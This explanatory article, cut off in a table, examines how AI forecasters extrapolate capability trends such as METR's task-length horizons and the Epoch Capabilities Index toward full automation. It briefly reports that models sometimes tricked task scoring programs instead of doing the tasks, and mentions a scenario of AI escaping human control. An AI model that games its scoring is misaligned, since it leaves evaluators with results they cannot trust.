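# Do straight-line trends in AI capability show how close we are to automating all work?

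## What does a straight line on an AI capability graph say?

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict later ones. The best-known example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers planned around for decades. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same method to what machines can do. They choose a quantity that has risen for years, such as the computing power used to train a model or the length of the tasks a model can complete, and plot it against time. If the points fall close to a straight line, they extend the line to find when it would reach a level that matters, such as the ability to do the work of a programmer, a scientist, or eventually anyone.

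*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI progress, calls extending such trends the "bread and butter" of AI forecasting and remarks that it somehow works well enough to be the state of the art. The conclusions can be far-reaching. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that if the recent speed-up of AI research by AI compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person). Fifteen days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google look nothing like the famous lines.

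### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so each centimeter might add one hour. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so each centimeter might double the number of hours. Most of the graphs in this debate have a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rising straight line means that the quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period of time.

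Suppose that the best AI model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It doubles three times in a year, so after a year the best model can complete eight-hour tasks. The table shows this growth over three years.

| Months from the start | Task length | Height on a linear axis (1 cm per hour) | Height on a logarithmic axis (1 cm per doubling) |
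|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 cm | 3 cm |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 cm | 6 cm |
| 36 | 512 hours | 512 cm | 9 cm |

The linear graph looks nearly flat at first, then rises so steeply that it would take a sheet of paper five meters tall to draw. The logarithmic one is a straight line that climbs three centimeters every year. The reason, which the mathematics magazine Plus traces back to Archimedes' time, is that multiplying within the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 corresponds to adding within the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. A logarithm turns the first kind of sequence into the second.

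If a quantity starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d). This is exponential growth with doubling time d. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d, which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. To forecast when the quantity will reach a target T, we solve for t, which gives d × log₂(T/H₀) months.

Starting from one hour, the model needs 7.4 doublings to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That would take about 30 months if each doubling lasts four months and about 52 months if each lasts seven. An error in the starting length shifts the forecast by a fixed amount. If the true length were only a tenth of the measured one, the forecast would slip by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace, however distant the target. But an error in the doubling time grows with every further doubling the forecast requires.

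Some authors describe growth in orders of magnitude or percentages instead of doublings. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. For percentages, Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* recommends the "rule of 72", by which something that grows at x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. It also points out that ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger.

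On a logarithmic axis, the step from one hour to two is the same height as the step from 1,000 hours to 2,000. A straight line therefore shows growth by a constant ratio, but not whether the two steps are equally hard or equally useful. The axis also has no upper limit, so a line that keeps rising will eventually pass any given level. The data don't show which level is the human one, so someone has to decide where to mark it.

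### What goes on the vertical axis

The oldest graphs show inputs, above all computing power ("compute"). A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, estimates that the compute used to train the leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling every four and a half to six months. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the human authors checked it.) Researchers can count inputs fairly well, but inputs don't measure what a model can do.

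Benchmarks come closer to measuring capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, which is awkward to extrapolate because it cannot exceed 100%. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, while experts reach about 90%. A far more capable model could score only a few points higher. The curve therefore has to flatten near the top even if models keep improving, and researchers then move to a harder test.

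Two newer kinds of measure avoid the ceiling. Combined indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), merge many benchmarks into one scale. Task-length measures, of which METR's is the best known, plot a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

People extend trends in economic outcomes the same way they extend trends in inputs. Revenue, for example, shows what customers will pay for. The essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. A later check of its predictions, *How did Leopold do* (2026), found a rate of at most $60 billion by March 2026 and counted this as the essay's clearest miss. The AI model Claude did most of that analysis, so the figure deserves some caution. On a logarithmic axis,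 the shortfall is about three quarters of a doubling, and one reader of the post replied that a miss of less than a factor of two did not seem that bad.

### How line-drawing entered AI forecasting

In 2020, Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential early report known as Biological Anchors. It projected when enough compute would be available to match a biological reference point, typically an estimate of how much the human brain computes, with a median date of around 2050. Later updates made the date earlier because algorithms and compute had both improved faster than the report assumed.

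*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the practice famous. Aschenbrenner wrote that models might well do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Axios (2024) put "Trust the trendlines" first in its list of ten takeaways from the essay, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*.

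The vertical axis of Aschenbrenner's graph was "effective compute", meaning physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. Each factor had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. The graph left out a further source of progress that Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or room to reason step by step.

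Aschenbrenner then matched points on the axis to human equivalents, likening GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. On this scale, another rise of the same size, about 100,000-fold in effective compute over four years, would lead from the high-school student to something like a colleague with a doctorate. The 100,000-fold figure is a little generous, because half an order of magnitude a year from each of two sources makes 10,000-fold in four years. The remaining factor of ten requires one of them to grow faster than its trend, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible for physical compute.

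The essay relied on the poor record of skeptics as evidence. Its best example is MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school competitions. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them when the benchmark came out in 2021. That August, professional forecasters predicted scores for June 2022, and the actual result, about 50%, was above the top of their range. By 2024 the best models scored over 90%. But the researchers who built MATH had also extrapolated from a trend, the rise in scores with model size. They judged that larger models alone would be an "impractical" route to strong mathematical reasoning and called for new algorithms. Extrapolation therefore succeeded with one trend line and failed, or at best half-succeeded, with another, and a forecaster in 2021 would have had to know which to trust.

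In March 2025, METR published its task-length graph, which showed a doubling time of about seven months. The graph soon replaced effective compute as the trend that people argued about. *AI 2027*, published a month later, describes a scenario in which AI progress runs out of human control within a few years. It extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", though some of its authors have said that their predictions did not mainly depend on the trend. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that people who already expected powerful AI before 2030 were using a "straight-lines-on-graphs argument" to justify themselves. In 2026, the critic added a note to the post saying that they seemed to have been wrong.

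Julian Schrittwieser's September 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is the fullest short defense of the practice. Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who earlier worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero, begins with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many commentators looked at small case numbers and ignored how fast they were doubling. Schrittwieser argues that people make the same mistake with AI. They see a model make mistakes at programming and conclude that it will never do the job, although a few years earlier a model that could program at all was science fiction. Or they chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has stopped.

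Schrittwieser counters this with two sets of data. The first is METR's graph, on which models released since its publication had landed on the line or slightly above it. Because METR tests mostly software, Schrittwieser adds GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, where the best model's work had come close to that of experienced professionals. Schrittwieser argues that when growth has been steady for years and across many fields, a sudden stop would be surprising, and anyone who predicts one should explain why. Schrittwieser predicts that models will work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one will match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

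Dated forecasts like these can be proven wrong, which is a point in their favor, and so far the trend line has underestimated task length. In December 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and a METR employee calculated in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this pace implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Eight-hour tasks are well within that range, at least on METR's tests and at a 50% success rate.

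### Three meanings of "full automation"

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* first applied their trend lines to the work of programmers and AI researchers. Full automation covers all work, and people use "full automation" to describe at least three different situations.

Automating all work can mean that machines are *able* to do every task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues used this sense in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

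Automating all work can also mean that machines actually do every task. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then it reaches widely used products, and then it has a measurable effect on the economy. The later stages can lag by decades, as when American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the gains showed in productivity across the sector. Software spreads faster. For example, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

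Even specialists can easily confuse ability with adoption. Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents about the "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and gave the same instruction about feasibility. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance for every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one explanation they suggest is that some respondents may have taken the second question to be about adoption. Sarma and colleagues also read it that way, stating that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the wording of the question rules this out.

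In the third sense, machines could keep a whole civilization running with no human work. Cotra proposed this milestone, called self-sufficient AI, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it would go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots for all of this. Besides the ability to do this work, it would need robots and factories that already existed or that it could build before the power failed. Cotra thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra also suggests weaker versions of the milestone, such as ones based on how many people a given population of AIs would still need and how expert those people would have to be.

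Self-sufficiency sets a lower standard of performance than doing every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, so it is not simply the hardest of the three. A later post in Planned Obsolescence grades automation by what a sector would lose if people left it. At "adequacy", the machines can keep producing alone, however badly. At "parity", removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only hold a computer back. Agriculture has not reached adequacy, since it would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without its machines, but all of it without its people. Self-sufficiency requires adequacy throughout the industries that keep AI running. Doing every task at least as well and as cheaply as people requires something closer to supremacy in every industry.

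Below, we use "full automation" to mean that machines are able to do every task in the economy at least as well and as cheaply as people. We refer to adoption and self-sufficiency by name.

### From a line to full automation

Extending the line gives only a future value of whatever the vertical axis measures, such as a time horizon of 500 hours three years from now. To get from that value to a date for full automation, a forecaster needs five premises.

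1. **The line measures a real ability.** The values rise because models are getting better at something, and not because of the way researchers chose the tasks, the models or the scoring.
2. **The line will continue.** Growth will go on at the measured pace, or a faster one, until the line reaches the finishing point.
3. **Success on tests carries over to work.** A model that completes a test task of a certain difficulty can also complete a comparable task in an actual workplace.
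4. **Forecasters can locate the finishing point.** Some height on the axis corresponds to machines that no longer need people, and there is a way of finding out which height it is.
5. **Automated tasks add up to an automated economy.** Once machines can do the kinds of task that the line covers, no other kind remains for which production still needs people.

People who disagree about the graphs are often disputing different premises. Schrittwieser mainly defends the second, and offers GDPval as a first answer on the third. Naam disputes the third, arguing that real work looks nothing like the lines, and this objection would hold even if METR's measurements were perfect. Epoch AI's main objection to the effective-compute graph concerns the fourth. Its researchers write that one has to go on "vibes" to say how much compute would match the world's best AI researchers.

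## How is the best-known line, AI task length, measured?

The first premise is that the line measures a real ability. Most forecasters now extend METR's line, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, on a scale from seconds to years. This is easier to understand than a benchmark score of 62%, which means little to someone who has never seen the questions.

### From tasks to a single number

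Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, nearly all of them from software work. The 66 shortest are single steps in a programmer's day that take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, whose tasks take one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files, only one of which has a name ending in ".sh". A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another task, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another and write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Every task comes with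 a program that scores the result.

METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no human measurement.

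Next, METR has each model try each task about eight times (six in the current procedure). The model works through a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. Each try counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, success means reaching the level that human professionals reached. Reviewers also look for tries in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct those results.

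METR now has the human time of every task and, for each model, a list of successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to these, which falls in an S shape from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, write the curve as

logit p = α − β × log₂ t

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
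- logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below.
- t is the human time of the task, here in minutes, so log₂ t counts how many doublings separate the task from a one-minute one.
- α is the model's logit on a one-minute task.
- β is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task gets twice as long.

At p = 50% the logit is zero, so α = β × log₂ t. Solving for t gives the model's 50% time horizon, t = 2^(α/β).

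If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. On this curve, the model has a 97% chance of succeeding at a one-minute task, 77% at a 16-minute task and 23% at a task of a little over four hours. With a larger β, the chance of success would fall more steeply around the horizon. With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of real models.

Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task in the fit by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as three tasks instead of nine.

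In the last step, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian emphasize that METR doesn't use the dates before this step, because it means the calculation doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially, and the growth is therefore a finding about the models.

### What an eight-hour horizon means

An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours. People often take it to mean that a model can work alone for eight hours, but METR rejects this reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code in one go. A model could also run for days without finishing what a person does in an hour. Schrittwieser's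 forecast of models that work on their own for a full day blurred the distinction between the time a person needs and the time a model runs.

A horizon describes the length of individual tasks, not the total volume of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

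Very long tasks of this kind may be rare. Cotra observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that teams routinely divide a month of programming into pieces, and that almost no project is a year-long task in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring how many days a large team would need instead. The two measures would hardly differ for one-hour tasks, since extra people can't help much with a single bug, but they would differ more as tasks get longer.

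According to METR, a model's 50% success rate at its horizon length comes partly from tasks it always completes or always fails, and partly from tasks it completes only some of the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found this consistency between tries at the same task across the whole dataset. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, the model either succeeded on every try or failed on every try, compared with about 60% expected if repeated tries were independent. Six or eight tries at one task therefore give much less information than the same number of tries at different tasks, so the precision of a horizon depends mostly on how many tasks there are.

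### Three versions of the line

METR has published three main versions of the line. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was clearly above the line and that growth might have sped up in 2024. From the seven-month trend, they calculated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

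METR published the second version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The table compares the doubling times on the old and new tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
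|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, but METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models instead of testing them again. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, although the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the line steeper. METR had also switched to different testing software but found this made little difference. It attributes the steeper trend to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

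Both later doubling times fall within the old confidence intervals for the same periods, where METR gives them. Still, "METR's doubling time" is ambiguous unless the tasks and years are specified, because the figures in the table alone range from three to six and a half months.

The 27-hour horizons of November 2026 come from the third version, in which Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment, at which the models did worse. The new doubling time is little more than half the figure in the 2025 paper, but longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024. Whether progress seems to have sped up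 during 2026 therefore depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison.

A forecaster should also take the starting level and the slope from the same version, rather than join points from different versions. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on the January tasks. Joining that to the 27 hours on the November tasks nine months later implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, whereas at METR's new pace 12 hours would have grown to almost 70. But the November tasks are harder, and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

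Task length must double 2.6 times to go from 27 hours to one working month. Models would reach that length around September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or around June 2028 if each takes seven months. The later date is at the start of the range Kwa and colleagues gave.

### Few long tasks, wide error bars

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It builds 10,000 new datasets by drawing task families, tasks and tries at random from the real data, allowing repeats. It then fits the curve to each dataset and records how much the horizon varies. This shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the suite.

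METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task length at four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote on METR's website in January 2026 that the interval should be taken at face value, and admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Kwa also saw little point in caring whether a new model scores 10% or 20% above the previous best.

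The long tasks added in the January version narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but the interval for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 was wide again, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated. It had 19 software-engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and hardly any remained. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

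The same shortage affected the 2025 results. That year the best models moved through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its estimated horizon was just under an hour because it failed all of the about six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those longer tasks were cybersecurity contests.

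With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can raise a horizon noticeably, and critics have pointed out that this makes the graph easy to game. The HCAST task descriptions are public, so a company could train its model on similar exercises in cybersecurity and machine learning. It might do so without intending to influence the graph, since AI companies want to improve these skills anyway, and the critics did not accuse any company of doing it deliberately. According to Kwa, companies can train on any task that a program can grade, and do so on a large scale, so METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overestimating real-world performance altogether.

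However, narrow training can't easily explain the whole rise. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model from 2024. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. o1's most common fault was giving up too early, and the tasks it failed were harder. Trying something else after a mistake is useful in almost any work with a computer.

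METR is short of long tasks, and adding more would be expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and, by one estimate, cost well over a million dollars. Kwa says this expense is why METR did only as much work as it needed for a sufficiently robust result.

### Whose hours are they?

The first dispute over human times is about who is timed. METR's contractors see a task for the first time, whereas professionals usually work on projects they already know. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held everywhere, a model with a five-hour horizon could replace between 17 minutes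 and an hour of a maintainer's work.

METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert, and says a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours. This definition is reasonable, but people who use the graph to predict when AI will replace experienced staff tend to forget it.

METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates human times, though people failed 272 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving out their attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa defends the method by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and that counting the failures would only make the measured times longer. Longer task times mean longer horizons, so on this point METR's method underestimates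 the models' horizons.

Estimated times are a more serious weakness. In the January suite, experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks, either because METR had no valid measurement or because too few people succeeded. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people completing them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task its writer contributed, METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

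In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the magazine Transformer, Nathan Witkin objected to researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Defenders answered that other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Witkin replied, also in Transformer, that many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed times and similarly unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train their models aggressively to do well on them. Agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence if they share the same faults.

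### Why the slope is firmer than the level

Most of these errors affect the height of the line much more than its slope. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long. On a logarithmic axis, this moves all the points up by the same distance and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The choice of average has a similar effect. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average human times by about 25%.

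Errors in estimated task length change the line's slope only if they differ between short and long tasks. METR argues that even these errors would have little effect, because its tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to one, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR estimates, and its estimates for the shortest were correct, the range would shrink to 12.3 doublings and the long-run doubling time would be only about 8% longer than METR's figure.

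ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data, using code that AI had mostly written. The original analysis treats the human time of each task as an exact number. ErnestScribbler replaced it with a range, to allow for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and guesses, and followed the uncertainty through to the final line. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved much more:

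- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
- An error in all human times as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The test could not detect one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether this happened.

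The reassurance applies mainly to the long-run trend. The recent acceleration is measured over a much smaller range of task lengths. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes fewer than five doublings, so if METR's times for the longest of these tasks were twice what they should be, the true doubling time would be more than a quarter longer than measured. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has raised this concern within the organization, because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

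The choice of human times may well have made the trend look steeper when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. Its time estimates are for engineers who have already spent a few hours learning the code. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One explanation they suggest is that the estimates understate a contractor's time most on the easy problems, which would stretch the range of task lengths and make the same progress look faster.

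### Are equal steps on the axis equally hard?

A single number can sum up a model's ability only if different models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. On METR's tasks they do, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Tasks that take people longer are also harder for the models. But METR's formula makes the stronger assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16.

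Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They required that f never fall as tasks get longer, and used the same f for all models. This let them estimate from the data how human time translates into difficulty for AI.

In a second version, they added item-response theory, the statistics examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. The model gave each task its own difficulty, which could be higher or lower than its human time suggests. It also let tasks from the same family deviate together, and accounted for repeated tries usually ending the same way.

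The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. In this collection, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph.

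Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been left out once. Both versions predicted better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. For most individual models the advantage was too small to be certain, so the evidence for it comes from all the models combined.

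The correction matters most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. Some of these models' corrected horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same, so the flat stretch barely changes estimates of what recent AI can do.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to fit METR's, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's line therefore seems to track a real and steadily rising ability at this collection of software tasks. The labels on the axis deserve less trust, because a given height does not always correspond to the number of minutes written beside it.

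This is a problem for extrapolation because forecasters want to know when models will handle tasks that take a human a month, and METR's January tasks stop at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay straight beyond that point. Horizons will rise sharply with only a little improvement in the models if there is another flat stretch among longer tasks, and will stall even as the models keep improving if there is a steep one. METR's formula could not reveal either stretch, because it assumes a straight line.

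Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves to the January data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

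## Do different capability graphs tell the same story?

Forecasters can't determine the shape of METR's trend line from its data alone, so they look to other graphs for support. The graphs seem to conflict mostly because they use different scales. On ordinary axes, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) climbs fairly steadily, time horizons rise faster and faster, and the score on a typical benchmark rises quickly and then levels off. But a graph that OpenAI published in November 2026 differs from the others in a way that no change of scale can explain.

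### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Models from 2022 score close to zero on today's hard benchmarks, and today's models score close to 100% on the benchmarks of 2022. Hardly any single test can therefore compare the two generations. The ECI gets around this with item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also applied to METR's tasks. It treats each benchmark as one exam question of unknown difficulty and each model as a student of unknown ability:

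score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability of a model that scores 50%.
- a is the benchmark's steepness. The larger it is, the faster scores rise as models pass the level D.

This is the S-shaped logistic curve again. The log-odds of a score equal a × (C − D), so the score shows how far the model's capability, C, is above or below the benchmark's difficulty, D.

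Suppose that a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, a logit of 2, so it is 20 points above A. On the hard benchmark, B scores 27%, a logit of −1, so it is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, a logit of 1, so it is 10 points above that difficulty. C is therefore 20 points above B and 40 above A, although A and C never took the same test.

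Real scores never fit together so neatly, and the steepness of each benchmark is also unknown. Epoch AI uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the recorded scores. The index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but most of the models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, so the index relies heavily on chains like the one from A to C.

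The benchmark scores determine only the relative sizes of the gaps. The formula would predict the same scores if we added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we doubled all the gaps and halved every *a*. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two points to fix the scale. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and has no meaning outside the index. The zero is also arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. METR has a scale in hours because it accepted less breadth. Nguyen and Fithian observe that Epoch AI gave up such a scale so that it could combine many benchmarks.

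Even the claim that two gaps are equal depends on the formula. On a logistic curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain as moving from 50% to 73%. A slightly different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well, but it would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The order of the models would hardly change, but a line that looked straight might bend a little.

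### One trend on three scales

Suppose the best model's ability rises by exactly 10 points a year, each five-point gain doubles the length of task it can complete, and one benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1. The three measures then change as follows.

| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 5% |
| 1 | 110 | 4 minutes | 12% |
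| 2 | 120 | 16 minutes | 27% |
| 3 | 130 | 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 | 140 | 4.3 hours | 73% |
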